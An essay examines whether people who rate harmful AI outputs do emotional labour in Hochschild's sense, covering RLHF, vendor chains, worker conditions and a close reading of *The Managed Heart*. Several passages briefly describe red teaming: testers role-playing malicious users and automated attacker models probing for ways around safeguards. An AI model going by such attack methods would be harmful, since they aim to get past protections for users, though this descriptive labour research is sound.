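# Emotional labour, paid and unpaid, among the people who rate harmful AI outputs: what Hochschild's framework says about their welfare

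## Who reads and rates harmful model outputs, and what does the work involve?

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge how harmful the models' outputs are. A rater looks at a chatbot's answer or a generated image, compares it with a written policy and records a score. The developer uses the scores to train the next version of the model and to build filters around it. Usually a vendor, either an outsourcing firm or an online work platform, recruits the raters and assigns their tasks. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term emotional labour for managing one's own feelings as part of a paid job. It is an open question whether rating harmful outputs is emotional labour in this sense and what that would mean for the raters' welfare.

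A total head count is hard to find. A single OpenAI project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media and reported in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Many people in this workforce, though, rate replies for quality rather than harm. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the replies. They check whether the chatbot flatters, condescends or pretends to be human, and the project runs separately from the safety teams that watch for threats and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). People do confide in ChatGPT, so these reviewers presumably read distressing conversations as well.

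### Why developers need human judgements

A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous sample of human writing. This stage doesn't teach it that refusing is better than giving instructions for making a poison. One standard way to add that preference is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply a rater would pick. If replies A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Scores of 2 for A and 0 for B give a chance of about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Raters don't need to see these later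 replies, so one rater's choice affects many outputs that nobody will read.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), developers use the method to make models less harmful as well as more helpful. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, an independent research organisation, has argued that only a person can tell whether a machine's text looks like something a human would write. Automated graders are now good enough that "only" is too strong, but so far their standards have largely come from people.

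Developers also need people to label the examples used to build guardrail models, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the chatbot replies. Each example needs the correct label, such as harassment or crime fiction. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, one participant described labelling harmful content as essentially a way to provide training data for automated labelling tools.

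Developers also need human ratings to check automated graders. For example, if raters flag 20 of 200 outputs as harmful and the grader passes 6 of those 20, the developer can see from those 6 where the grader fails.

### One item from start to finish

In a mild, invented example, a rater reads a prompt in which a user asks a chatbot for a letter that will scare a neighbour into dropping a noise complaint. The model responds with four polite sentences, the last of which mentions that the writer often sees the neighbour's daughter walking home at half past three.

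The rater checks the guideline's section on harassment, which has a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe), under which a threat need not be explicit and an implied threat to an identifiable person scores at least 3. The letter contains no abusive words, so a keyword filter would pass it. To score it, the rater has to work out how the neighbour would take the last sentence. The rater decides that it is a threat and enters a 3. The guideline keeps 4 for outputs that include a plan, and although a time and a route home are arguably half of one, the rater stays with 3. The rater ticks "intimidation" and writes that the letter is polite and contains no stated action, but the line about the walk home lets the neighbour know that someone is watching the child.

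If the task also asks for a preference, the rater compares the output with a second one, in which the model declines to write anything frightening and instead drafts a civil letter proposing a time to talk. The rater marks the second as better and submits the rating. The next item could be a question about pill doses, a joke about a religious group, or a cake recipe included as a control.

Projects differ in layout but involve similar tasks. Annotators judge whether an output is harmful, rate its severity and assess whether a safety measure worked, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). A freelance journalist in California profiled by Nieman Lab works mostly in 30-minute blocks on the platform Outlier, rating replies in anonymised chat histories against a rubric. The pace can be much faster. A Guardian report, reproduced by the sociologist Antonio Casilli in *The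 Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater of Google's AI products who had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

A second layer of contractors may check the scores. According to the documents Tech Times UK describes, reviewers on OpenAI projects look for signs that a rater has used AI, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously quick work, and must not tell the rater which signs they found. Reviewers can't use AI either, including Grammarly and translation software. The documents cover OpenAI's contractors in general, not safety work in particular. If the same ban applies to safety work, raters have to read unpleasant texts themselves, without having a chatbot summarise them first.

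The scores are less reliable than a number on a scale suggests. One Project Lily reviewer complained that the rules constantly shift and often clash, according to Tech Times UK. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording drew harm ratings up to 100 points apart. It attributes this to annotators responding to whatever stood out on the surface, and adds that people without expert knowledge of, say, nuclear reactors may have no settled view of the danger. The invented letter has the opposite problem, since its wording is harmless and all the harm lies in what the reader infers.

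### Rating, red teaming and content moderation

A red teamer attacks the model. For the letter, the red teamer would have written the request, tried different approaches until the model complied, and documented what worked. Red teamers therefore have to simulate harmful content as well as observe it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) stresses this difference. Red teamers may be subject experts or crowdworkers, and developers also use language models to attack other models.

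A content moderator reviews what people post. If the angry neighbour put the letter on a local forum, a moderator would decide whether it stayed up. That decision immediately affects someone's post, whereas a rater's score affects only the model and its filters.

Moderation, data labelling and red teaming are nominally separate jobs, but one person may do more than one of them. In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who did what their study, *AURA* (2024), calls responsible AI content work. Of these, 25 (37%) did at least two of the three jobs. The most common combination was moderation and labelling, at 20 people, and only 4 people (about 6%) did all three. Of the 22 people the researchers interviewed, 3 did all three, but the researchers chose interviewees for variety and drew many of them from the survey, so the two groups can't be combined into a larger sample.

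These numbers are only a rough guide to raters, because the survey's nearest category, data labelling, includes plenty of work that has nothing to do with model outputs. The survey also predates most of the present industry. It does show that job titles are a poor guide to what people read all day, especially for red teamers, since 5 of the 9 surveyed also did labelling, moderation or both. Most of the people surveyed spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or producing content, but the median for red teamers was 15.

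Vendors further blur the line between rating and red teaming. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, says that several workers have sued Scale AI, a large American data-labelling company. Some describe having to hold conversations with a chatbot about poisoning or murder, which is effectively red teaming. Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers of such topics in advance and that they can stop a task at any time.

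### From the AI company to the rater

Companies use vendors partly because of the volume of content. A participant in *Organization Matters* said that a company can review a small dataset by hand, but that the scale of generative AI has pushed companies to hire large third-party teams to label harmful content.

Google's contracting chain is among the better documented. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies Google with thousands of workers who rate and moderate the output of the Gemini chatbot and of Google's AI search summaries. The report that Casilli reproduces also names Accenture and, formerly, Appen as suppliers. Other chains are longer. For example, Scale AI, whose clients have included OpenAI and Microsoft, owns the platforms Outlier and Remotasks, so a task can pass through two companies before it reaches a worker. Meta, which has invested some $14 billion in Scale AI, confirmed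 to Fortune (2025) that it uses contractors to improve its training data. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes newer platforms, such as Mercor and Micro1, that supply AI companies with lawyers, programmers and other professionals.

Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, distinguish two types of vendor by how they manage workers. Business process outsourcing firms, the kind of company that also runs call centres, use human supervisors, while crowd platforms use software.

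Employment terms tend to depend on the vendor. Pidoux and colleagues found that outsourcing firms in Africa employ people on short-term contracts. Companies such as Surge AI and Turing usually engage people as contractors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Some of the workers suing Scale AI allege that the company reported them as contractors when they were employees. The *AURA* survey's results are more favourable, with 78% full-time employees and 21% full-time contractors, but Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their vendors, which probably missed most platform freelancers.

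Raters live in both rich and poor countries. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 large firms across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly serving North American and European clients. One of them is Sama, whose Kenyan staff classified disturbing text for OpenAI under a contract that became public in 2023. Casilli, who interviewed click workers from 30 countries for a book, told AFP that most data labellers live in low-wage countries and are between 18 and 30. One Venezuelan woman in the AFP report works for five platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia. In the United States, GlobalLogic has an office of workers in Austin, Texas, and the American union CWA found that conditions for the country's data workers resemble those in poorer countries. AI companies also hire some workers directly. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles a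 graduate in Canada who joined xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as a trainer. These sources all cover many kinds of data work, including image labelling and moderation, so they show where the industry is but only roughly where people rate harmful outputs.

### What software screens in 2026, and what still reaches people

Software now does much of the first reading of model outputs, and also carries out many of the test attacks on models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of safety tests in which attacker models wrote the hostile prompts, and another in which they held whole conversations with the model and changed tactics according to its answers. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for ways around the safeguards. Once a model is in public use, guardrail models screen both users' prompts and the model's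 answers.

People are still involved in the process. OpenAI's Astra tests also drew on prompts from human red teamers, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers, engaged through data work platforms, who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Figures for human labour are much harder to find than figures for GPU hours, so the division of work between people and machines has to be partly inferred.

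As the models improve, judging them takes more specialised knowledge, such as chemistry or less common languages, and AFP found vendors recruiting people who have it. Raters also see new kinds of harm early, because no filter has been trained on examples of them yet. One red teamer in the *AURA* interviews doubted that anyone could fully automate work at "the bleeding edge of technology". People are also needed when a model's verdicts are inconsistent. Another interviewee described running one prompt four times over a list of 100 terms to pick out the sexual ones, and asked what to do if every run gave a different answer.

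According to a September 2025 summary on Slashdot, internal documents seen by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a Google system that could rate responses automatically. In the CWA survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

If that replacement goes as planned, the obvious cases will be automated first. A filter that catches open slurs and passes on only the doubtful items will leave raters with less to read, but a larger share of it will be like the letter about the walk home. Raters will still see some slurs, because someone has to check the filter using a fair sample that includes them.

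## What did Hochschild mean by emotional labour and emotion work?

The rater who scores the letter about the neighbour's daughter never meets the person who asked for it. Arlie Hochschild developed her ideas by studying jobs in which a customer sees or hears the worker and the worker's manner is part of the service. *The Managed Heart* (1983) begins, though, with a worker who had no customers, a seven-year-old boy in an English wallpaper factory. Karl Marx had found the boy's case in evidence given to a commission on child labour in 1863. The boy worked sixteen hours a day, and his mother knelt beside the machine to feed him because he couldn't leave it. Marx asked how many hours of this were fair, and at what pay, but he thought it more basic to ask what becoming an instrument at all does to a person.

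Hochschild compares the boy with a twenty-year-old flight attendant trainee at the Delta Airlines training centre in Atlanta in 1980. A pilot tells 123 trainees that their smile is their biggest asset and that they should use it, and the young woman writes herself a reminder to smile. Her job is a good one, with starting pay of $850 a month, health insurance and decent hours. But in Hochschild's view, her employer makes use of part of her self, as the boy's did. The factory used the boy's arm, and the rolls of wallpaper would come out the same even if he hated them. The trainee's product is a contented passenger, so she has to look as if she enjoys the work, which is easier if she does. Both workers can end up feeling that the part of them in use is no longer theirs, which Hochschild calls estrangement. Flight attendants told her that they wore their smiles much as they wore the uniform.

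### The definition on page 7

Hochschild calls the trainee's effort emotional labour. On page 7 she describes it as calling up or holding down feeling to keep up an outward appearance that puts other people in the right state of mind, which in an aircraft cabin is a sense of being in safe and friendly hands. In a footnote, she formally defines it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", and says it has exchange value because the worker sells it for a wage. She uses emotion work and emotion management interchangeably for the same acts "done in a private context where they have use value".

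Exchange value is what a thing sells for, and use value is how useful it is to the person who uses it. A party guest who works up gaiety for the host's sake is doing emotion work, while a flight attendant who does the same for passengers is doing emotional labour. The inner effort may be identical, but the airline has bought the attendant's. The contrast is a little looser than it appears in the footnote, because in Marx's economics anything that sells must also be useful to its buyer, and passengers do get some good out of a smile. The sensible reading is that private emotion work is useful but not for sale.

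Hochschild doesn't always follow her footnote. On page 118 she describes emotion work as something that companies buy and workers sell, and on page 12 she says that every functioning society uses its members' emotional labour, much of which must be unpaid. Other scholars distinguish the terms differently. Götz, who writes on the ethnography of work, defines emotion work as the inner, invisible handling of feeling, and emotional labour as that handling together with its effects.

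The difference matters for anyone whose job stirs up feelings that no customer sees. On Götz's reading, such a person does emotion work during paid hours. Under the footnote's strict wording, their effort has no obvious name because it isn't private and creates no display. In the preface to the 2012 edition, Hochschild returned to the simple division and called emotion work the unpaid form of emotional labour.

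### Feeling rules

The party guest makes the effort because guests are supposed to be cheerful. Hochschild calls such expectations feeling rules. They cover how strongly a person ought to feel something, for how long, when and where. She had set out an earlier form of the theory in *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure* (1979), an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. She argued there that every ideology comes with views about the right things to feel, and that people have to work on themselves to live up to them. She also argued that middle-class families prepare their children for this work more than working-class families do. In an example on page 158 of the book, a middle-class boy who spills ink on the new rug gets into more trouble for doing it in anger than for the damage.

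Her fullest example of a feeling rule is a wedding. A recent bride wrote that the rehearsal that morning had been chaos, that nobody had helped her dress until she asked, and that some of her best friends couldn't come. She cried on the way to the church, and crying made her feel worse because she believed that this was the happiest day of one's life. She told herself to be happy for the friends, relatives and presents, but her misery lifted only when she caught the groom's eye from the far end of the aisle.

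Hochschild imagines a psychiatrist looking for the source of the bride's anxiety in her childhood. A sociologist would notice that the bride was measuring her feelings against a standard that, like the white dress, she hadn't invented. Hochschild grants that the bride probably had other motives, such as wanting the misery to stop or wanting to please her in-laws, but thinks that people pursue those motives within the rules.

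In a footnote on page 60, Hochschild distinguishes wrong feelings from false ones. A feeling is wrong when it differs from what the person thinks they should feel, and false when it differs from what they appear to feel. The crying bride's feeling was wrong but not false, because she didn't hide it. If she had smiled all the way to the church, it would have been both.

In private life, people mostly maintain these rules through hints, such as asking a friend whether she isn't thrilled about someone's news. Hochschild adds on page 75 that people with authority have more say in the rules. A parent shows a child how frightened to be of the new bull terrier on the block, and a supervisor comments when a secretary's cheerfulness fades.

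### Surface acting and deep acting

Someone whose feeling doesn't suit the situation can change their expression or change the feeling itself. Hochschild took this distinction from the theatre, mainly from Constantin Stanislavski, the Russian director who wanted actors to experience a feeling instead of imitating its outward signs.

In surface acting, a person changes their expression but not their feeling. One of Hochschild's students remembered a housemother at her boarding school, a religious fanatic who told the girls that their parents would go to hell. When the school fired the housemother, the whole dormitory wept. The student was delighted, but she secretly stared at a bright light until her eyes watered and made sobbing noises. Later, alone on the playground, she jumped for joy.

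In deep acting, a person works on the feeling itself, so that the right expression follows. A young man whose close friend had had a mental breakdown noticed that his roommate was taking the news harder than he was. He thought he ought to be more upset, so he tried to picture the state his friend was in, in a hospital hundreds of miles away. Hochschild counts this as deep acting even though nobody was watching. A person can also try to will a feeling to start or stop, as the bride did. Stanislavski thought little of that method and told actors to imagine the circumstances and let the feeling arise by itself.

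Delta taught its staff to do much the same. In a refresher class, Hochschild heard experienced attendants explain how they got rid of anger at passengers. One relaxed her neck muscles and breathed deeply. Another repeated to herself that she mustn't let the passenger get to her. A third thought of the shouting drunk as a small child scared of flying, and found that she was no longer angry. The instructor had once put up with a passenger who cursed and threatened her, and learned afterwards that his son had just died. Now she pretended that something similar had happened to every furious passenger.

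Surface acting is easier for a minute or two, but Hochschild argues on page 90 that keeping up a gap between what one feels and what one shows is a strain over the long run, and that people try to close it by changing either the feeling or the display. Since the job fixes the display, they usually have to change the feeling.

### From gifts to company policy

Hochschild thinks managed feelings work like gifts among friends and relatives. She borrows an example from the sociologist Peter Blau, in which a new clerk in a government office asks an experienced colleague for advice and owes gratitude in return. The clerk can put on a grateful face or try to feel grateful, and Hochschild compares the second to paying in gold instead of silver. In another example, a woman gave her friends a more generous gift. Her aunts and uncles had written her off as an old maid at nineteen, and on her thirty-second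 birthday, still single, she wanted to brood all day. When her friends came to cheer her up, she tried to feel what ice cream and balloons are supposed to make people feel, and she ended up having a good time.

These exchanges aren't always fair. Hochschild points out that people of lower status, such as servants and many wives, give more appreciative laughter and attention than they get back. But friends can argue about the terms or leave.

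Hochschild uses "transmutation" for a company's takeover of this private system for profit. Delta trainees learned to treat the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as personal guests. One new graduate said she looked for her sister's eyes in a stranger's face, because that made her want to do more for him. The feeling was her own, but the company had chosen what she should use it for, written the manual, and kept passengers' letters of complaint and praise in her personnel file. The passengers did not have a guest's obligations. Trainers warned that a passenger might snap at an attendant for no reason, and told trainees not to take it personally, because he was snapping at the uniform.

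Transmutation can also fail. In the 1970s American airlines moved to bigger planes and longer flights without hiring staff in proportion. A union official at Pan American estimated that the old ratio of staff to passengers would have required twenty attendants on a flight that now had twelve or fourteen. Attendants could no longer treat 375 people as guests. Many went back to surface acting, with quicker and narrower smiles, and some described themselves as going "into robot". In Hochschild's account, therefore, deep acting at work depends on whether staff have time for it.

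### The bill collector

Under Hochschild's definition, emotional labour can involve unpleasant feelings. She calls the flight attendant and the bill collector the toe and the heel of the corporate world, since one delivers the service and the other collects the money. At the collection agency she visited, training took about an hour. A new collector received four albums of recorded model calls, filled in a form for his state licence and sat down at a telephone with his accounts. Collectors worked under false names. A sign reminded them to catch the customer off guard, and the boss would ask why they couldn't get madder.

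The feeling rules for collectors required them to suppress trust, whereas flight attendants had to suppress suspicion. Delta encouraged attendants to see passengers as guests or children, while the agency encouraged collectors to see debtors as loafers and cheats, which made it easier not to feel sorry for people who were mostly poor. One collector privately believed that most debtors were honest, and said the boss would fire him for admitting it. Another called a woman who was withholding payment on a rented piano because the company had never delivered the stool. She told him she was a teacher and a school principal, and he eventually slammed down the phone. She complained about him for twenty minutes. An airline would have put the complaint in his file as an "onion" letter, but his boss laughed and congratulated him.

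The agency collected by telephone, so debtors could not see its collectors. The footnote's phrase "facial and bodily display" must therefore include tone of voice, which Hochschild allows for in her three tests for jobs that involve emotional labour.

### What people learn from their own feelings

Hochschild's main worry about transmutation is its effect on what she calls the signal function of feeling. Sigmund Freud argued that anxiety warns a person of danger. Hochschild extends the idea to every emotion, and says that people's feelings tell them how what they see relates to them. For example, a student had agreed to give a party with an old friend, and cancelled the day before. He tried to feel ashamed but felt only relief. He concluded that the friendship couldn't have meant much to him, which he hadn't known before.

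Hochschild accepts that feelings often mislead people, but she argues that a person without feelings would be no more rational, because they would have no way to tell which facts matter to them. She thinks it is best to treat a feeling as a clue and then correct for it.

Hochschild's best illustration comes from the same refresher class. While the instructor explained how to reduce anger, one attendant drummed her finger on her notebook and finally whispered that she was livid. Attendance was compulsory, but a few colleagues had skipped the class without penalty. Delta gave attendants free travel to it, but often bumped them off their flights home to make room for paying passengers. Her last journey had taken two days. Hochschild saw the instructor handle this skilfully. The instructor admitted that the travel was a nuisance, said that it was out of her hands, and described how she had talked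 herself out of being angry with a woman who once snickered through her class. The attendant relaxed and stopped complaining, although her anger had been a fairly accurate response to the way the company treated its staff.

The example depends on Hochschild's reading of one woman's gestures, and the attendant may have kept complaining elsewhere. But the same pattern appears in Hochschild's account of the training. The classes taught ways to get rid of anger and treated its causes, such as crew size, as facts of life. The official vocabulary reinforced this, since supervisors never spoke of an obnoxious passenger, only of an "uncontrolled" one.

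Hochschild writes on page 21 that an attendant whose deep acting succeeds may lose track of what she would otherwise have felt, while one who changes only her outward expression keeps her feelings but may come to think of herself as a phony. She later sorts workers into three stances toward the job according to how they handle these risks.

Hochschild writes on page 9 that emotional labour is "potentially good", noting that nobody wants a surly waitress or a crabby bank clerk. Millions of strangers deal with each other fairly pleasantly every day because somebody is making the effort. Her moral objection is to exploitation, and she traces the problem to how employers and society reward the work.

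### What her evidence can support

Hochschild wrote on page 12 that at such an early stage the best use of her material was "to point, to illustrate, and to comment". One of her three sources was a questionnaire she gave in 1974 to 261 students in two classes at the University of California, Berkeley. She asked them to describe a deep emotion, and then an occasion when they had changed a situation to fit their feelings or their feelings to fit a situation. The second request practically asks for examples of emotion work, so the answers can't show how often people do it. She admits that she was looking for a certain kind of answer. Of the 260 responses she analysed, 33% of the women's and 18% of the men's used the language of emotion work unprompted. That suggests a difference in how women and men talk about feeling, and perhaps in what they do about it.

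At Delta, Hochschild sat in on classes and interviewed twenty officials. She also interviewed thirty flight attendants from several airlines, twenty-five of them women, for three to five hours each. She chose Delta because it was an extreme case, with a strong reputation for service, thorough training and no flight attendants' union. Delta shows how much an employer can demand of its workers' feelings, and an average airline would presumably demand less. Her evidence on bill collectors is much thinner, because she interviewed only five, starting with the head of Delta's billing department. She called this a mini project.

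Interviews like these are good evidence that deep acting happens at work and of how trainers teach it, but weak evidence about whether it harms workers, because Hochschild had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's health. Managers at Delta and United told her that sick leave, drinking and depression had increased since the workload rose, but those were impressions, and the attendants also had long shifts, disturbed sleep and exposure to ozone.

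Her estimate of how many people do emotional labour is also rough. She puts it at about a third of American workers, made up of a quarter of men's jobs and over half of women's. She worked from occupational categories, and concedes that only asking workers and employers would give a precise answer. (The publisher's summary, on the University of California Press website, has the figure for men as a third, which doesn't match the book.)

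Nearly all her informants were also Americans of the 1970s and early 1980s. In the 2012 preface she reports that when the psychologist Batja Mesquita talked about emotional labour to Japanese people, they didn't know what she meant. Hochschild thinks this is because attention to other people's feelings is so built in in Japan that it is harder to notice as work. There is no reason to expect raters in Nairobi or Medellín to share the feeling rules of Berkeley students.

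The same preface adds many occupations to the list. Hochschild mentions the salesclerk in an expensive boutique, who manages envy, and the stock trader, who manages panic. Drawing on the legal scholar Terry Maroney, she also includes judges, who may have to go through evidence of murder, dismemberment and child rape, and suppress horror and pity while appearing impartial. That material is much closer to what raters of harmful outputs read than anything a flight attendant encounters, although Hochschild doesn't make the comparison with raters. The judge's job requires appearing calm in front of a courtroom full of people.

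## Does rating harmful outputs meet Hochschild's tests for emotional labour?

Raters don't work in front of the public. Many work at home, and in a vendor's office only colleagues and supervisors might see them wince. This matters because Hochschild lists three characteristics common to jobs that call for emotional labour (p. 147). First, the worker has face-to-face or voice-to-voice contact with the public. Second, the worker has to produce an emotional state, such as gratitude or fear, in another person. Third, the employer can use training and supervision to control, to some degree, what workers do with their own feelings.

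Hochschild applied these tests to particular jobs, not to whole occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classed both diplomats and mathematicians as professionals, but she thought emotional labour was crucial only to the diplomat's work. Some clerks represent their company to customers all day, while others deal only with envelopes, letters and manila folders. She doesn't discuss people who rate machine outputs, so whether they meet the tests has to be inferred from her wording and examples.

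### A rater at a screen

Rating is hard to fit to Hochschild's contact test because raters don't interact with the public. The rater who scored the threatening letter never dealt with the user who requested it, or with the neighbour. Project Lily's reviewers read real conversations, but their critiques go to OpenAI, not to the user. Contact needn't be spoken, since Hochschild was writing before live chat and it would be pedantic to exclude a customer-service agent who types sympathetic replies.

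The requirement to produce a feeling in someone else is harder to dismiss, because a rater who prefers the civil letter to the menacing one helps to train a chatbot that will calm or upset many strangers, possibly more than a flight attendant meets in a career. But under Hochschild's definition, the worker's own manner has to produce the other person's state of mind, and users never see a rater's face or hear a rater's voice. The rater's influence is like that of the designer of a comfortable aircraft seat, who also makes passengers feel better and can do it in any mood.

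Of Hochschild's tests, raters come closest to meeting the one for employer control. Vendors supervise them closely, although the rules that journalists have described cover scores, speed and the use of AI tools, not feelings. Still, any scoring guideline implies a rule about feeling. A rater whose daughter walks home alone should give the letter the same score as anyone else would, and the eightieth threat of the day should get the same score as the first. Raters who can't put their feelings aside will eventually be told that their scores are inaccurate.

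Some employers also train workers to manage their feelings. In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, a review of support for social media moderators, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) recommended that firms teach new staff stress management and ways to soothe themselves at their desks. A vendor that gave raters the same training would be doing something quite like Delta's refresher class, though Delta wanted calm attendants for the sake of its passengers, while resilience training is meant to keep workers well, or at least in the job. The review covers moderators, and it is unclear how many raters get such training.

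### The steelworker

Reading hundreds of threats is upsetting whether or not anyone is watching, but Hochschild writes that the emotional burdens of a job may have little to do with emotional labour (pp. 153–154). She says that jobs at every level of society impose such burdens, and that in poorly paid work in particular, the task is often to suppress frustration, anger or fear, or feelings of any sort. She calls this "a terrible burden, but it is not in itself emotional labor".

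Hochschild's example is a steelworker who hangs pieces of metal on a machine that washes and paints them, then takes them off. He may hold back his feelings to concentrate, and at lunch he may follow his workmates' rules about which sexual jokes are funny. But the company takes no interest in how he manages his feelings, and his product is painted metal. She says much the same of the steelworker who walks on beams hundreds of feet up, the parachutist, and the truck driver with a load of explosives. They all have to suppress fear, but because of "practical, not emotional, demands". Their effort isn't directed at other people, and nobody could judge its success by how other people feel.

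A rater holds back disgust for the same reason the driver holds back fear, to do the job properly. The reviewer checks whether a 3 should have been a 4, and the score is equally useful whether the rater was calm or in tears when entering it. In this respect the rater is closer to the boy in the wallpaper factory than to the flight attendant.

A rater may still make an inner effort. In a note, Hochschild describes an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, who showed university students films of simulated woodworking accidents, including one in which a circular saw drove a plank through a man's midsection. The researchers told the students to detach themselves on the first viewing and to get involved on another. To detach, students reminded themselves that it was only a film, concentrated on how the crew had made it, or decided that the workers had been careless. They managed their feelings in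 front of a screen, with no customer to please. Hochschild uses the experiment to illustrate deep acting, but deep acting alone doesn't make a job emotional labour.

### The judge

One argument for counting raters compares them to the judge in Hochschild's 2012 preface, who has to stay impartial about atrocities much as a rater has to apply a scale evenly. Hochschild counts judges even though no supervisor checks their feelings, and an appendix to her original book lists "Lawyers and judges" among the occupations with substantial emotional labour. She also says on page 153 that many jobs meet only two of the three tests, so a job can apparently fail one and still qualify.

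But her examples all fail the same test, the one for supervision. Social workers, day-care providers, doctors and lawyers deal with people and try to affect how they feel, but they have no "emotion supervisor" close at hand. They supervise themselves, guided by professional norms and clients' expectations. In her summary on page 156, Hochschild exempts "the true professions" from the supervision test but not from the other two. The judge fits this pattern, since the parties in court have to believe that they are getting a fair hearing, and the judge's manner helps persuade them. Raters have plenty of supervision, but they don't deal with the public or try to affect its feelings, and Hochschild waives neither of those tests.

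Another passage of the preface gives more support to the view that raters do emotional labour. Hochschild mentions soldiers, firefighters, professional football players and high-rise window-washers, who "face a real chance of experiencing pain or loss of their own". She then refers to "other forms of emotional labor", which implies that these jobs involve it too. But a high-rise window-washer has no more of an audience than the steelworker she excluded in 1983. She doesn't explain the change, and this may just be a loose list in a short preface. If she did mean to include these jobs, emotional labour no longer requires an audience and raters easily qualify. It seems safer to rely on the chapter in which she sets out the tests and argues for them.

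Another argument for counting rating as emotional labour is that employers need raters to have feelings. The rater of the letter may notice the line about the daughter because it is chilling. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 people who work or have worked in trust and safety, the departments that deal with harmful content and behaviour on online platforms. They concluded that emotion is an asset in this work rather than a weakness. They draw on Wang's extension of Hochschild's ideas, which describes "controlled empathy", a skilled balance of feeling and thought that workers use to fit messy real situations into a bureaucracy's fixed categories. This is a fair description of what raters do when they decide between a 3 and a 4.

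Shulruff and Menking also quote a darker version of this argument from the media philosopher Amit Pinchevski. He argues that content moderators "are paid for their traumatic vulnerability", which is useful to the platform only while it doesn't stop them working. Neither argument is about raters. Pinchevski relied on press reports about moderators, and most of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had been managers or directors, who had far more say over their work than a contractor on a platform.

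Even so, the argument probably carries over to raters, and it shows that a developer can profit from a rater's unease. But that unease is what Hochschild calls a signal, from which the rater learns something about the text, whereas a flight attendant's warmth is meant to affect the passenger. An employer may exploit both, but only the attendant's warmth meets Hochschild's tests for emotional labour.

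### Two workers who do perform

Some workers in jobs related to rating, such as red teamers, have to play a part. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) coined the term "interactional labor" for the red teamer's cycle of playing a malicious user, anticipating the harm, documenting it and starting again. For example, a red teamer might take on the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will produce racist material.

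Pendse and colleagues compare red teamers to actors, and the comparison is good for technique. Like Stanislavski's students, red teamers imagine circumstances and speak as if they were in them, and one at a 2023 hacking conference said that attacks based on personal experience got more interesting results. But red teamers perform for a language model rather than an audience. They want the model to produce a forbidden answer, and the result doesn't depend on whether anybody feels anything.

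The model's presence may matter to the red teamer, however. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner who got answers wrong. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, though still above the baseline. This suggests that people can react physically to a simulated partner much as they would to a person, though applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation. Hochschild's tests don't account for this reaction, because the jobs she studied always involved a real person to please or frighten.

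Michael Geoffrey Asia had a job that did involve contact with customers. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes how he trained as an air cargo agent in Nairobi, couldn't find work in aviation, and became a data labeller at Sama. To supplement his pay, he took a second job as a "chat moderator" for New Media Services. He exchanged romantic and sexual messages with paying users while pretending to be someone else, and didn't moderate anything.

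Asia usually played three to five invented profiles at a time. He might be Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student in California, in one window and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man in Florida, in another. Several workers shared each profile, so he often took over mid-conversation and had to read back to learn the character he was playing. He earned $0.05 a message, and each message had to meet a minimum length. The company tracked how many messages he sent, how fast he replied and how well he kept users engaged. He couldn't refuse or skip a conversation. As a straight man, he found it revolting to answer another man's request for sex as a willing woman, but he had to stay polite and seductive.

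Asia's work is emotional labour on almost any reading. He dealt with the public by text, so he would fail the contact test only if it strictly required a voice. He had to make lonely people feel wanted, and the company sold that feeling. He also describes the estrangement that Hochschild warned about. When the platform checked that its workers weren't bots, he found himself insisting that he was a real woman, with periods and a dating history, though he only had to show that he was human. A non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife about the job, and he felt that he had no love left for her. Hochschild heard a milder version from a World Airways flight attendant, who came home from long trips exhausted but couldn't stop giggling and chattering.

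Asia's account is one man's testimony, supported by interviews with seven colleagues. The summary page, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), lists him as the current Secretary General of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for workers like him. He describes the job in specific terms and supplies screenshots of the recruitment terms, but he couldn't establish the job's connection with AI. He suspected that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or even that some users believed they were already talking to one, but the company never told him.

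The table compares the three jobs, taking each in its pure form.

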